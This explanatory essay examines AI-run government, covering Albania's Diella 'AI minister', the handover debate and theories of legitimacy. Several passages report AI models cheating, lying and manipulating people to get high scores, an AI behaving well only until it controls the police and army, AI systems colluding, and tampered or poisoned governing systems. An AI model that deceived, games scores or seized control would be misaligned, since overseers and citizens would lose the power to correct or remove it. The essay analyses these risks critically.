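# Democratic control of a government run by AI

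## What it would mean for AI to run a government

An AI-run government is one in which AI systems make most decisions about policy and how to carry it out. No such government exists. Governments already use AI to answer citizens' questions and draft documents, and in September 2025 the prime minister of Albania presented a chatbot as a member of his cabinet. Some writers argue that people should eventually give governing decisions to AI systems that have proved capable and trustworthy. A deliberate transfer of this kind is called a handover.

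"AI runs the government" could describe a country where software schedules rubbish collection or one where software declares war. Which decisions move to AI, and on what terms, determines whether the handover could be rightful and who would decide policy afterwards.

Legitimacy is the moral right to rule, as distinct from power or competence. A junta may control a country firmly and run it competently without having any right to govern it. Delegation means giving another party the power to make certain decisions, on terms that the delegating party can in principle change or end. For example, a parliament delegates when it lets a central bank set interest rates but keeps the power to amend the bank's statute. Economists call the party that delegates the principal and the party that acts for it the agent. A democracy contains a chain of these relationships, from voters to legislators to ministers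 to officials. An AI system could be added as another agent at the end of the chain, or it could replace several of the existing agents.

An AI agent needs an objective, a written or trained statement of what it should pursue and which limits it must respect. Alignment is the degree to which the system actually pursues what its makers intended. If a ministry told a system to shorten hospital waiting lists and it did so by striking patients off them, it would have followed the wording of its instructions but not their purpose. A coordination problem is a situation in which people acting separately miss an outcome they could reach by acting together. For example, fishing fleets may each take slightly too much until the stock collapses. Much of what people want from any government is help with such problems.

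### What governments do

Governing involves several jobs, and road safety illustrates most of them. Somebody sets aims, such as how much travel time a country will give up to prevent deaths. Somebody chooses policies to serve those aims, such as a lower speed limit in towns. Officials and courts decide individual cases, such as whether a driver keeps her licence. Other people carry out the decisions by putting up signs, posting licences and paying contractors. Police and bailiffs enforce the decisions against anyone who does not comply. Voters, legislators and ministers appoint and remove the people who do these jobs.

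Some of these functions matter more than others in determining who rules. A state could automate nearly all decisions on individual cases and most of the work of carrying out policy and still have a human government in the ordinary sense, as long as people chose the aims and policies and could dismiss whoever ran the machines. A state whose human clerks and police carried out policies chosen by an AI system would be much closer to an AI-run government. The power to appoint and remove is especially important because whoever holds it can in principle regain the other powers.

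Policy is also harder to separate from individual decisions than such a list suggests. A procurement office that awards thousands of contracts, each on its merits, decides over the years which firms survive and which towns get good roads, even if nobody ever voted on those outcomes.

### How far AI can be involved

Within any one function of government, AI's role can range from giving advice to making decisions that no human can overturn.

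| Rung | What the AI system does | What people do | Result if people do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Supplies facts, forecasts or options | Decide for themselves | No decision |
| Drafting | Writes the rule, letter or ruling | Edit, adopt or discard the text | The draft has no force |
| Decision with human approval | Picks an outcome | Sign before it takes effect | The outcome does not take effect |
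| Decision with human veto | Picks an outcome and acts on it | Stop or reverse it if they object | The outcome stands |
| Decision no human can overturn | Picks an outcome and acts on it | Live with it | The outcome stands |

The biggest step is from approval to veto, because it reverses what happens when nobody acts. An overworked official who must approve decisions will hold them up, but if the same official has only a veto, they will go through unread. How much control the official has in practice under either arrangement depends on time, information and habit. Drafting carries more influence than its low place on the ladder suggests, since whoever writes the first text also chooses what to leave out.

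A country could reach the top rung by passing a law that forbids appeals against a system's decisions. It could also get there with appeals still allowed, if the system acted too fast, or ran too much of what the country depended on, for anyone to reverse what it did.

A state can be on different rungs for different functions. For example, a government could take advice from AI on its aims, have AI draft its regulations, let AI decide tax cases subject to a veto, leave traffic lights entirely to software, and keep all appointments in human hands. People would still make the main policy choices, so this would not be an AI-run government. A government starts to count as AI-run once most decisions about both policy and execution are at the veto rung or beyond. When humans must approve each decision, they still decide, at least on paper.

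Three other subjects are related to this one but distinct from it. The first is the regulation of AI companies. A country could regulate the firms that build AI strictly, through licences, audits or fines, while using no AI in its own offices. The second is a seizure of power by an AI system. AI would then be in charge, but nobody would have delegated power to it, so there would be no terms of delegation to examine. The third, ordinary office automation, is harder to distinguish from government by AI. A pension computer that multiplies years of service by a rate set in statute exercises no discretion, because the legislature chose the formula. A system that judges which of five builders has offered the best plan for a bridge does exercise discretion, which makes it a candidate for the ladder.

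### Attempts so far

Most of the well-publicised attempts to put AI into government have stayed near the bottom of the ladder or failed to reach it. Romania's government introduced Ion in March 2023 and billed it as the world's first AI councillor. Ion was meant to analyse and summarise what Romanians wanted, which would have been advice about aims. *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, an article by the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the prime minister's live "dialogue" with the tool was staged. Ion's website stopped responding in early 2025.

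In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI in writing and revising the country's laws. This work involves choosing policies, a more important function than most government chatbots perform, but the country's human rulers still enact the laws.

A few people have tried to get AI into elected office. Kayser-Bril traces these efforts back to 2017, when a Russian YouTuber started a petition to put a virtual assistant called Alisa on the presidential ballot. There is no sign that he ever submitted the candidacy. Researchers in New Zealand followed with SAM, a bot they presented as a future representative of the people, but they abandoned its social media accounts two years before the next general election. Two other attempts reached the ballot, both under a human's name. Andrew Gray, who stood for the British parliament in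 northern England as an "AI-powered" candidate, won 99 of about 36,000 votes. Victor Miller won 327 of 11,500 in the 2024 race for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming.

### Albania's Diella

Albania has given an AI system the title of minister, a grander title than any of these. Its government launched the system, Diella, in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people find services and fill in forms on e-Albania, the portal through which the state delivers hundreds of its services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

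On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama, who was about to begin his fourth term as prime minister, presented a new cabinet that included Diella. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) describes the post as oversight of all public procurement, the contracts through which the state buys goods, works and services. Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", arguing that nobody could bribe or frighten a machine. The South Tyrolean news site stol.it reported that Diella would in future decide by itself who won public tenders.

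Rama had plausible reasons for the promise. He later told the *New York Times*, as reported in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, whereas Albania is a country of cousins where it is hard to be impartial. He was also thinking of the European Union, which Albania hopes to join by 2030 and which has made progress against corruption one of its main demands.

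#### Legal standing

Diella is not a minister in any ordinary legal sense. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) recounts that Diella was not in the new cabinet of 16 that President Bajram Begaj approved on 15 September. Article 2 of the decree instead gave Rama responsibility for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Analysts had read the president's earlier mandate to form a government the same way, according to CP24 (2025). Reports from those days can mislead on this point. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* counts a virtual ministry among the things the decrees created. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025) gives Diella the formal title of Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, which exists but does not carry the legal responsibility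 that the decree gave Rama.

The constitution appears to rule out anything more. DW reads Article 100 as requiring every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an "AI minister" has no constitutional basis, because a minister must answer to citizens, which an algorithm cannot do.

Rama's side answered on 18 September with a video in parliament. The avatar, in traditional Albanian dress, asked lawmakers to judge it by its function and not its origin, and argued that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). This legal argument is weak, because a constitution that doesn't mention flesh and blood can still imply that ministers are people by giving them duties that only people can perform.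 Lawmakers did not get to debate it, because opposition members shouted and banged their desks and the speaker suspended the session after 25 minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that this suited Rama well, since the opposition was arguing about an avatar instead of the government's programme.

#### What Diella has decided

No public record shows that Diella had decided any tender by late 2026. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role, and the IT expert Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot". *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Rashela Shehu, 2026) reported that four months later Semanaj still saw no public sign of change. That same month, a government summit in Dubai gave Diella an award for forward-looking innovation.

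The chatbot has had 3 million interactions with the public and handled 160,000 documents, according to the government's own count, published in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* in November 2026. This work is part of carrying out decisions, and most of it looks like ordinary automation.

Albania's plan to use AI in procurement is detailed but has not yet been carried out. At a 2026 press conference published by the Albanian Government, Rama said that local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and that the World Bank had cleared them without objection. Diella would gather data on each business from more than 40 public registries, so that firms would no longer have to collect paperwork and officials could no longer tamper with it. The system would then take over drafting technical specifications, calculating the maximum budget,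 and reviewing and evaluating offers. Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj has given autumn of next year, apparently 2027, as the target for bringing AI into procurement, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. As late as November 2026, Rama was announcing that work on the new system was beginning, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella.

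It is hard to say where the finished system would stand on the ladder, because the government has described it in several ways. In September 2025 the government promised that Diella would decide awards by itself. It has since said that human officials will always take the final decision, which would put the system on the approval rung. At the press conference, Rama described something closer to a veto, in which Diella evaluates the offers and anyone with a complaint can have the whole process reviewed by hand. In November 2026 he spoke of AI that analyses risk and prepares documents, which is advice and drafting. He also said, in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, that "contrary to what was said at the beginning" the process would not stay closed off on Diella's screen.

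The differences matter to a firm that loses a tender. If officials approve every award, one of them has signed the decision and can explain it. But uncontested awards take effect without a human having judged them if officials review an award only when a bidder complains.

#### Who builds it and who answers for it

AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, is under investigation for corruption in procurement. In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior AKSHI officials. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, prosecutors accuse the officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Courts have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. As of August 2026 prosecutors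 had not indicted any of the accused, and the development of Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

The case weakens Rama's argument about the country of cousins, because the people who make and operate the software still have friends, though it does not show that anyone has corrupted Diella. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital government quoted in 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, says that the main question is who controls the data and guarantees its integrity. Kayser-Bril argues that an opaque system could make collusion safer, because officials who favour a bidder today must leave some trace, whereas someone who altered the code or poisoned the training data might leave none. Rama's promise of review by hand partly answers this concern. A fresh evaluation of the bids could expose a wrongly chosen winner, but only in tenders that somebody contests, and by August 2026 the government had not fully set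 out how Diella would oversee tenders. Responsibility for the technology is also spreading, since a new state-owned company, Albanian Digital Solutions, now operates alongside AKSHI and is to recruit specialists for the project.

Rama told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that no machine carries democratic legitimacy, and that every decision with public effect must still have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a name that people can call to account (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026). For Diella as a whole, the name in the decree is Rama's own. It is less clear who answers for a single decision because, as Hazizaj told DW, Albanian law does not define who is legally accountable for what an AI system does.

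Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, has already had to work out whom to sue. Shehu lists the defendants as the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama, and a private company that helped produce the avatar. Bisha signed a one-year contract in December 2024 for a virtual assistant on e-Albania, and says nobody told her it would become a minister. She wants €1 million in damages. The government rejects her claim, and a court in Tirana has refused to suspend Diella immediately but has let the case continue.

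## The case for handing government to AI, and the replies

Edi Rama hoped a machine could take bribery out of one part of government, and he still wanted a person to answer for every decision. Some writers would go much further and let AI systems govern whole countries, because they expect such systems to govern better. Their case has four premises:

1. Government exists to serve people's interests.
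2. AI will serve those interests better than politicians do.
3. People can know well enough that the AI is aligned.
4. A handover would cost nothing else of comparable weight.

Supporters of a handover conclude that AI should govern by comparing it with politicians as they are today. But a country could also keep its politicians and give them AI to work with, so supporters need to show that a handover would be better than that too.

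### Scott Alexander's essay

The blogger Scott Alexander defended handing power to AI in *Against Against Handover*, published on Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. He distinguishes two views that he thinks critics confuse. Successionists believe AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even if it kills them or overrides their interests. Alexander rejects this as the very thing AI safety is against. Handoverists believe humans should put their own interests first, and that aligned AI in positions of control may serve those interests well. He finds handoverism plausible.

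Successionists do exist. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that describes humanity as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. But Teslo doesn't think the view is common, and she mostly criticizes handoverism. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have consented to one.

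Alexander blames much of the resistance to government by AI on a nationalist view of the state as the highest expression of a people's life. He prefers the liberal view, in which the state is a service that provides coordination, public order and redistribution. People will automate rubbish collection if robots do it more safely and cleanly, and he thinks they should apply the same test to legislators.

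He then sets out five proposals, from weakest to strongest. The first would give a country AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself, the second would amend the constitution to let an AI run for president, and the third would give each citizen an AI delegate to vote and negotiate for them. For the second, Alexander imagines the 2028 American election with JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Claude 10, a perfectly aligned successor to the models that the AI company Anthropic makes today. In this scenario, Claude 10 is better than its rivals in every measurable way. It is cleverer, cannot lie and wants nothing for itself, and it consults wiser people where it is weak. It has thought about when to follow its own conscience and when to defer to the public, and its policies are closer to yours than any other candidate's. Alexander asks whether you would vote for it.

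He expects many readers to insist that such a candidate must have some hidden flaw. He replies that machines already exceed some human limits, since a woodworking machine can cut a right angle to within a tiny fraction of a millimetre. He also argues that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama can't have cared much about having a president who looked like them, so they presumably wanted competence and good character, which Claude 10 has more of. And he thinks refusing is dangerous, because fifty more years of political decline would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation.

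Claude 10 is assumed to be competent and aligned in the thought experiment, so anyone who still refuses to vote for it has to say what else they would lose. But voting for it commits a person to less than it may seem. An AI president elected under the American constitution would serve a fixed term alongside Congress and the courts, and people would keep the power to appoint and remove it, including by choosing somebody else at the next election.

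The stipulation that Claude 10 is closer to your views than any rival also cannot hold for every voter. If a voter agrees with Vance about everything, no other candidate can be closer to that voter's views. In a divided country, millions of people would face a superb candidate whose aims they opposed.

In the passage that Teslo quotes, Alexander makes his strongest proposal, which does not rely on elections. He says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity.

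### Government as a service

A household can see whether the contractor has emptied its bins, and the council can replace a contractor that hasn't. A legislature has much wider powers than a rubbish contractor. It decides which services will exist, who must pay for them and whom the police may arrest, and it can rewrite the rules by which people might replace it. Alexander calls the president "merely a public servant", but an employer can dismiss a servant. His comparison therefore supports automating the work of government better than it supports giving up the employer's powers.

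Jack Despain Zhou, who writes the blog Tracing Woodgrains, doubts that there is one set of interests for an AI to serve. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes every person and every group as a coalition of wills competing for control. In his view, any permanent settlement among them has permanent losers, who are right to reject it. He concludes that nobody could trust a single force with authority over everyone.

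A defender of handover can answer that parliaments also make decisions that some of their citizens oppose. If disagreement alone ruled out government by AI, it would rule out every other government too. But the losers of an election accept the result partly because they may win the next one, so Zhou's objection is much stronger against an AI that rules permanently than against one that voters can replace.

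In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020) argues that the first purpose of politics is to find a society's fundamental values, because nobody can rank policies without them. People would settle the values, and AI would then find and enact the policies that best serve those values. By technocracy he means a state in which technical experts hold power over policy but do not choose its goals. He calls his defence "shallow" because it leaves many objections for others to examine, including those about bias, privacy and freedom.

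### Technical skill and the ability to govern

Sætra asks readers to imagine that a society has found a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. The box takes in goals and constraints and gives back policies. In rigorous tests it has clearly outperformed human experts and made no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He asks whether the society should use it. In 2020 he did not think AI was ready, and he writes that readers can consider his paper null and void if AI never becomes this good.

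AI has become far more capable since then. Sætra's examples of machine superiority were chess, Go and a computer game. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training language models on human feedback, lectured on the state of the field. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), a summary of the lectures, treats the automation of mathematics as having already happened and forecasts that AI research will follow.

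AI's achievements in mathematics show that it can solve very hard problems once somebody has stated them exactly. A computer can check a proof line by line, and a failed attempt hurts nobody. By contrast, a minister who raises the pension age may wait decades to learn whether the decision was wise, and never sees what would have happened otherwise. She also has to choose which problem to take up, bargain with opponents, notice when an agency sends her false figures, and persuade people to comply. An AI may also be good at these things, but its success in mathematics is weak evidence that it is.

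The experiments that Sætra cites come closer to government, although they are old by the standards of AI. In one, the "AI Economist" set taxes in a simulated economy, where it raised productivity and reduced inequality even though the simulated taxpayers could game the system. In another, WeBuildAI, people helped to design an algorithm for a service that transports donated food. The algorithm made the service more efficient, and its results seemed fairer to the people who had helped design it. Sætra calls such examples limited and hypothetical. They also left out much of what makes governing hard, since the tax system faced no political opposition and the food service could not coerce anyone. Albania's Diella has not yet provided a larger test.

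Even a very capable system might govern badly in a badly run state. *Potential negative effects of artificial intelligence in Kazakhstan's public sector* (2026) reviews research that attributes the most serious harms of government AI more to the institutions that authorise and use it than to isolated technical failures. The causes include gaps in the law, poor data and uncertainty about who is accountable. A defender of handover could reply that it would also remove many of those institutions. But an AI that replaced the officials would still inherit their records and laws, at least at first.

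### Dispersed knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no person or small group could gather the knowledge that each individual has of their own affairs. A baker may know, as no ministry does, that her regular customers would switch to rye if wheat bread became more expensive. In a market she can act on this knowledge without reporting it to anyone, and her orders for flour affect prices, from which other people can learn what is scarce. Hayekians therefore want to leave most decisions to markets. Sætra counts this among the traditional arguments against technocracy, and suggests that wide participation could bring some of the dispersed knowledge into an AI's decisions.

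AI weakens one part of Hayek's argument, because AI systems could read a million reports a day and revise plans to fit them, which no planning office could have done. They could also collect more information. *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (2021), a study of contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic, discusses how algorithms help a state make people "legible", so that it can record and act on more of their lives, and how they tend to centralise data and decisions.

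Greater computing power doesn't make people honest, though. If an AI system allots steel, a factory manager has a reason to overstate his needs. Some of the knowledge also doesn't exist until people face a choice. A commuter may not know how much she would pay for a faster train until somebody offers her one at a price. Protecting privacy further limits what data the system can collect. Sætra assumes that AI could govern with data that does not identify individuals, but such data would leave out much of the local knowledge Hayek had in mind.

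Hayek's argument is a stronger objection to central planning than to government by AI. It is a good reason for an AI government to attempt less, for example by leaving bread and steel to the market and confining itself to taxes, roads and courts, as many human governments do. But ministers lack the same knowledge and can process less information, so the argument is a poor reason to expect an AI government to do worse than they would at the same tasks.

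### Competing values

In *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, a *New York Times* article about Albania's plans for Diella, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Andrew Sorota argue that algorithms can optimise efficiency but cannot decide between competing values, and that such decisions are central to democratic politics.

This claim is wrong if it is about what AI can do. A language model can recommend hospitals over schools and give its reasons, and any system that divides up a budget gives a weight to each thing it pays for. The claim is stronger if it is about who should decide. No calculation can prove how much travel time a country should give up to prevent one death on the roads. People who disagree about this need a way to settle it that the losing side can accept, and being good at calculation does not entitle anyone to settle it for them.

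Sætra would accept much of this, since he leaves fundamental values to people. But values and policies are hard to separate, and he says himself that technical issues are also political. Almost everybody values both safety and freedom of movement, but they start to disagree when a council proposes to cut the speed limit outside a school. If citizens vote only on general values, the AI will make the controversial trade-off, and if they state their values exactly enough to determine the speed limit, they have more or less chosen the policy themselves. His defence works best when people agree on the goal and differ only about how to reach it.

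Schmidt and Sorota want AI to help people govern themselves, and they offer Taiwan as a model. After Uber arrived there in 2013, taxi drivers, passengers and regulators came into conflict. Taiwan used a platform called vTaiwan, with AI tools, to let large numbers of people deliberate about what to do. AI can advise people by summarising thousands of comments, finding shared concerns and explaining a bill in plain language, while people still make the decision.

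A handoverist might answer that people will spoil good advice, much as a weak chess player would lose games by overruling a computer. The comparison holds where everyone agrees on what counts as winning, as they do in chess. When a legislature overrules an AI's plan for taxis, it may have made a mistake, or it may care more about drivers' incomes than the AI did.

### Knowing that an AI is aligned

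An AI that governed a country well could also use its abilities against the people living there, so the case for handover needs good evidence of alignment. Some people who build these systems say they don't have that evidence. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote a warning from inside the company that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

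Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he does not think anyone can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

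This weakens Sætra's suggestion that people who cannot follow an AI's reasoning could judge it by its results. A system that has learned to pursue scores will look best on whatever its supervisors measure. Successful trials also prove less about an AI than about a bridge or a vaccine. A misaligned AI has good reason to behave well while humans can still switch it off, but not once it controls the police and the army.

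Defenders reply that their claim is conditional. Alexander supports putting aligned AI in control, and someone can agree with him while thinking that no present system qualifies. But then the case doesn't support a handover now, and Teslo doubts that people could ever determine that an AI was benevolent. Defenders also reply that voters elect politicians without being able to read their minds. It is fair to ask for equal standards, but the risks differ. A dishonest president needs the help of many people who may refuse, and eventually leaves office. If copies of one AI model filled every ministry, they might all share the same fault.

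An AI could also serve the wrong people. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter *AI #191* (2026), warns that powerful parties will pressure the firms that make governing AIs to slant them. Sætra accepts that putting AI in power partly means empowering the companies that create it, many of which want to maximise profit. For this reason, he thinks any AI made by humans would need close supervision.

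### Other losses

Sætra assumes the AI is competent and considers five objections to being governed by it. The first, drawn from Aristotle's description of humans as political animals, is that people need to take a full part in politics to be satisfied. Sætra replies that most citizens take little part now, and that Aristotle can also be read as ranking the philosopher's life above the statesman's. The second is that people will not see a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. He answers that they would still debate and choose fundamental values, which might be easier to understand than today's politics. Both answers depend on separating values from policies. They also leave open whether governing well could give an AI any right to rule, which is a question for theories of legitimacy.

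Some people object that computers should never make decisions that affect human wellbeing. Sætra points out that this rule would forbid self-driving cars, automated fraud checks and even the software that helps a car brake. He is right that the rule is too broad, but his examples don't count against a narrower rule that computers should not decide whose interests give way. Governments often have to make that kind of decision, whereas braking software serves an aim that everybody in the car shares.

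The fourth objection he considers is that nobody can fully control a system they don't understand. He replies that politicians already rely on economists whose methods they cannot follow. The philosopher John Danaher answers that having a problem today is no reason to accept a more serious form of it. Danaher uses the word algocracy for rule in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in public decisions. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* takes a position between the two, arguing that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. For example, a family might lose its housing benefit and be unable to appeal because nobody can give the reason, even if the system's results are good on average.

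Sætra concedes the most to the last objection, which concerns accountability. Ministers now answer for their officials, but he admits that this would not work if politicians no longer controlled the AI. He suggests making the AI's producers legally responsible, or setting up a human council to supervise it. He also insists on backup systems and ways for people to intervene, since the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many models that had learned from normal behaviour. A council could supervise the AI only if its members understood enough to foresee problems and the country could still run without the AI.

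Mowshowitz sees a further loss if AI replaces juries. He accepts that AI would apply the law to the facts more accurately than a jury does, but he argues that juries exist to check the system, prevent abuses and protect people from too strict a reading of the law, not to be accurate. He would keep a human jury and let it put questions to AIs. The jurors could still go against the AI's answer, but they would have to do so deliberately.

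Sætra has since sounded more cautious. He said in Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra* that every democracy contains some technocracy, but "we should be wary of trying to go all out". A University of Oslo page presents his argument as a challenge to people who value human involvement in politics, since they may need to find new and stronger defences of it.

### The dispute of November 2026

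Executives at OpenAI and Meta joined the debate in November 2026 without naming Anthropic. Early in the month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". He said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control and voice would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

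Three days later the news site Axios reported that such remarks were a response to a view common inside Anthropic. Axios's anonymous sources, as summarised in Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, said that some employees associated with Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, shared the view that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this account, saying that Amodei had consistently supported human oversight and that the company trained Claude to preserve it.

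Amodei replied on X, in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full, that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks this argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. In effect, he rejects the premise that nothing else important would be lost by handing government to AI.

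He distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. His views on automation are mixed, and he wants limits in some areas, including the use of AI to build more capable AI. He also accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. Yeni Şafak reports that the rivals worried privately about a political backlash against talk of ceding control, which may also have motivated them.

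Some critics do not believe the denial. The Straits Times notes that Amodei predicted in late 2024 that AI systems "will be the leaders", and that in February 2026 he spoke of wanting to "turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases. The first remark is a forecast, and the second may concern tasks rather than government. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) relies on Amodei's writing and on what he calls much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Zhou cites a 2023 Anthropic slide about an imagined "utopia ruled by God in a box". Statements by Amodei's colleagues are better evidence of support for handoverism at Anthropic than of his own support for it.

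It is hard to say how widespread the view is. Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and that the share is higher inside the companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay, so the figure is best treated as a rough impression. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that the view is a "silent consensus", but that the people who hold it don't always think it is good, so many of them may expect a handover without wanting one.

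Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing is clear for driving a car, which is a task, and for choosing a country's foreign policy, which is governing. Procurement is harder to classify because many separate awards can add up to a policy. An official who automated every such task could hand much of the government to AI without ever deciding to. Amodei acknowledges "countless other examples and hard cases" but offers no general rule for them.

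Mowshowitz argues that people who reject handover have no stable alternative. He thinks the other plans he has seen would either lead to something worse or soon fall apart, and that the only way out is not to build superintelligent AI. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, proposes an alternative in which many competing AI systems check one another and humans stay in control. This would work only if the systems did not collude, and people would still have to judge which system was right when they disagreed. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that a single model could pose a material risk of extinction. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called in late November for an international agreement that humans must always retain control over AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His proposed guardrails require that people can tell when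 AI is going wrong and step in, but no one has yet worked out how to do this with a superintelligent system.

If Mowshowitz is right, a handover might be the least bad option in a world with superintelligence. That is a much weaker claim than saying AI ought to govern. Teslo describes a developer at a large AI company who took this position. He did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he believed nobody could now stop it. If he is wrong about the last point, people can still choose not to build superintelligence.

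## Whether governing well would give an AI the right to rule

An AI could govern a country better than any politician and still lack legitimacy, the moral right to rule. Philosophers usually include two things in this right: a legitimate ruler may use force to carry out its decisions, and people have some duty to obey them, even when they think a decision is mistaken. Whether people believe that an AI government is rightful is a separate matter, which surveys can measure. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) points out that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without drawing on the political philosophy about it. That philosophy contains several rival theories, and they give different verdicts on four imaginary cases:

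- An AI that nobody chose takes charge of a country and governs it flawlessly.
- An AI wins a fair election for a five-year term and governs alongside a parliament and courts, as Scott Alexander's Claude 10 would.
- An AI wins the same election, but its term never ends.
- A country accepts great wealth in exchange for control that it can never get back.

The last case comes from the American columnist Ezra Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian translation of his *New York Times* column of 18 October 2026. Klein asks Americans to imagine a big red button that would make China, which stands for AI in the parable, a superpower far ahead of every other country. If they pressed it, they would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and machines to do their work. But they would barely understand what was happening at the frontier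 of science and the economy, and they would permanently lose control.

### Good results as grounds for rule

The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks a government's legitimacy depends only on its results. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003) and *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he treats a vote as a small share of power over other people, because the winning policy also binds those who voted against it. In his view, nobody has a right to such power unless their having it makes things go better. Parents may give orders to a three-year-old because this is good for the child, and they can lose that right by using it badly. Similarly, he thinks a government is legitimate if it produces better results over time than any feasible alternative, and he does not count democracy itself as one of those results. He expects democracy to do best in modern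 societies, but this prediction could be wrong.

On Arneson's view, an AI would have the right to rule if it produced better results than the feasible alternatives, whether or not anyone had chosen it. This standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because the alternatives include elected politicians with excellent AI advisers. The comparison must also count the risk that the system goes wrong after decades in power and nobody can remove it.

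The results of a form of government can include its effects on the people who live under it. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill discussed the old saying that a good despot would be the best ruler. He supposed that the despot had "superhuman mental activity" and asked what kind of people would develop under such a regime. He thought they would become passive, because few people bother to inform themselves about matters they cannot affect. In reply to a similar worry, Sætra said that most citizens take little part in politics now. Mill's argument depends on evidence, so someone who agrees with Arneson could accept it and oppose AI rule for that reason, or reject it after seeing how people fared.

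In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz gives results a different role by describing authority as a service to the people who live under it. On his account, a tax office has authority over a shopkeeper if she will come closer to paying her fair share by following its rules than by working out for herself what she owes. Its rules must reflect reasons that already apply to her, such as her duty to help pay for hospitals. When the office has authority, she should act on its ruling instead of weighing the question again, since otherwise she would bring back the mistakes it helps her avoid.

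Raz's test doesn't require an authority to be elected or human. But a ruler can pass the test for some people and some subjects while failing it for others. For example, Raz says an expert pharmacologist may know enough about drugs to be outside the government's authority on drug safety. Raz thought states claim much more authority than they have. Few people would know more than a superb AI on any subject, so it might have wider authority than any human government does.

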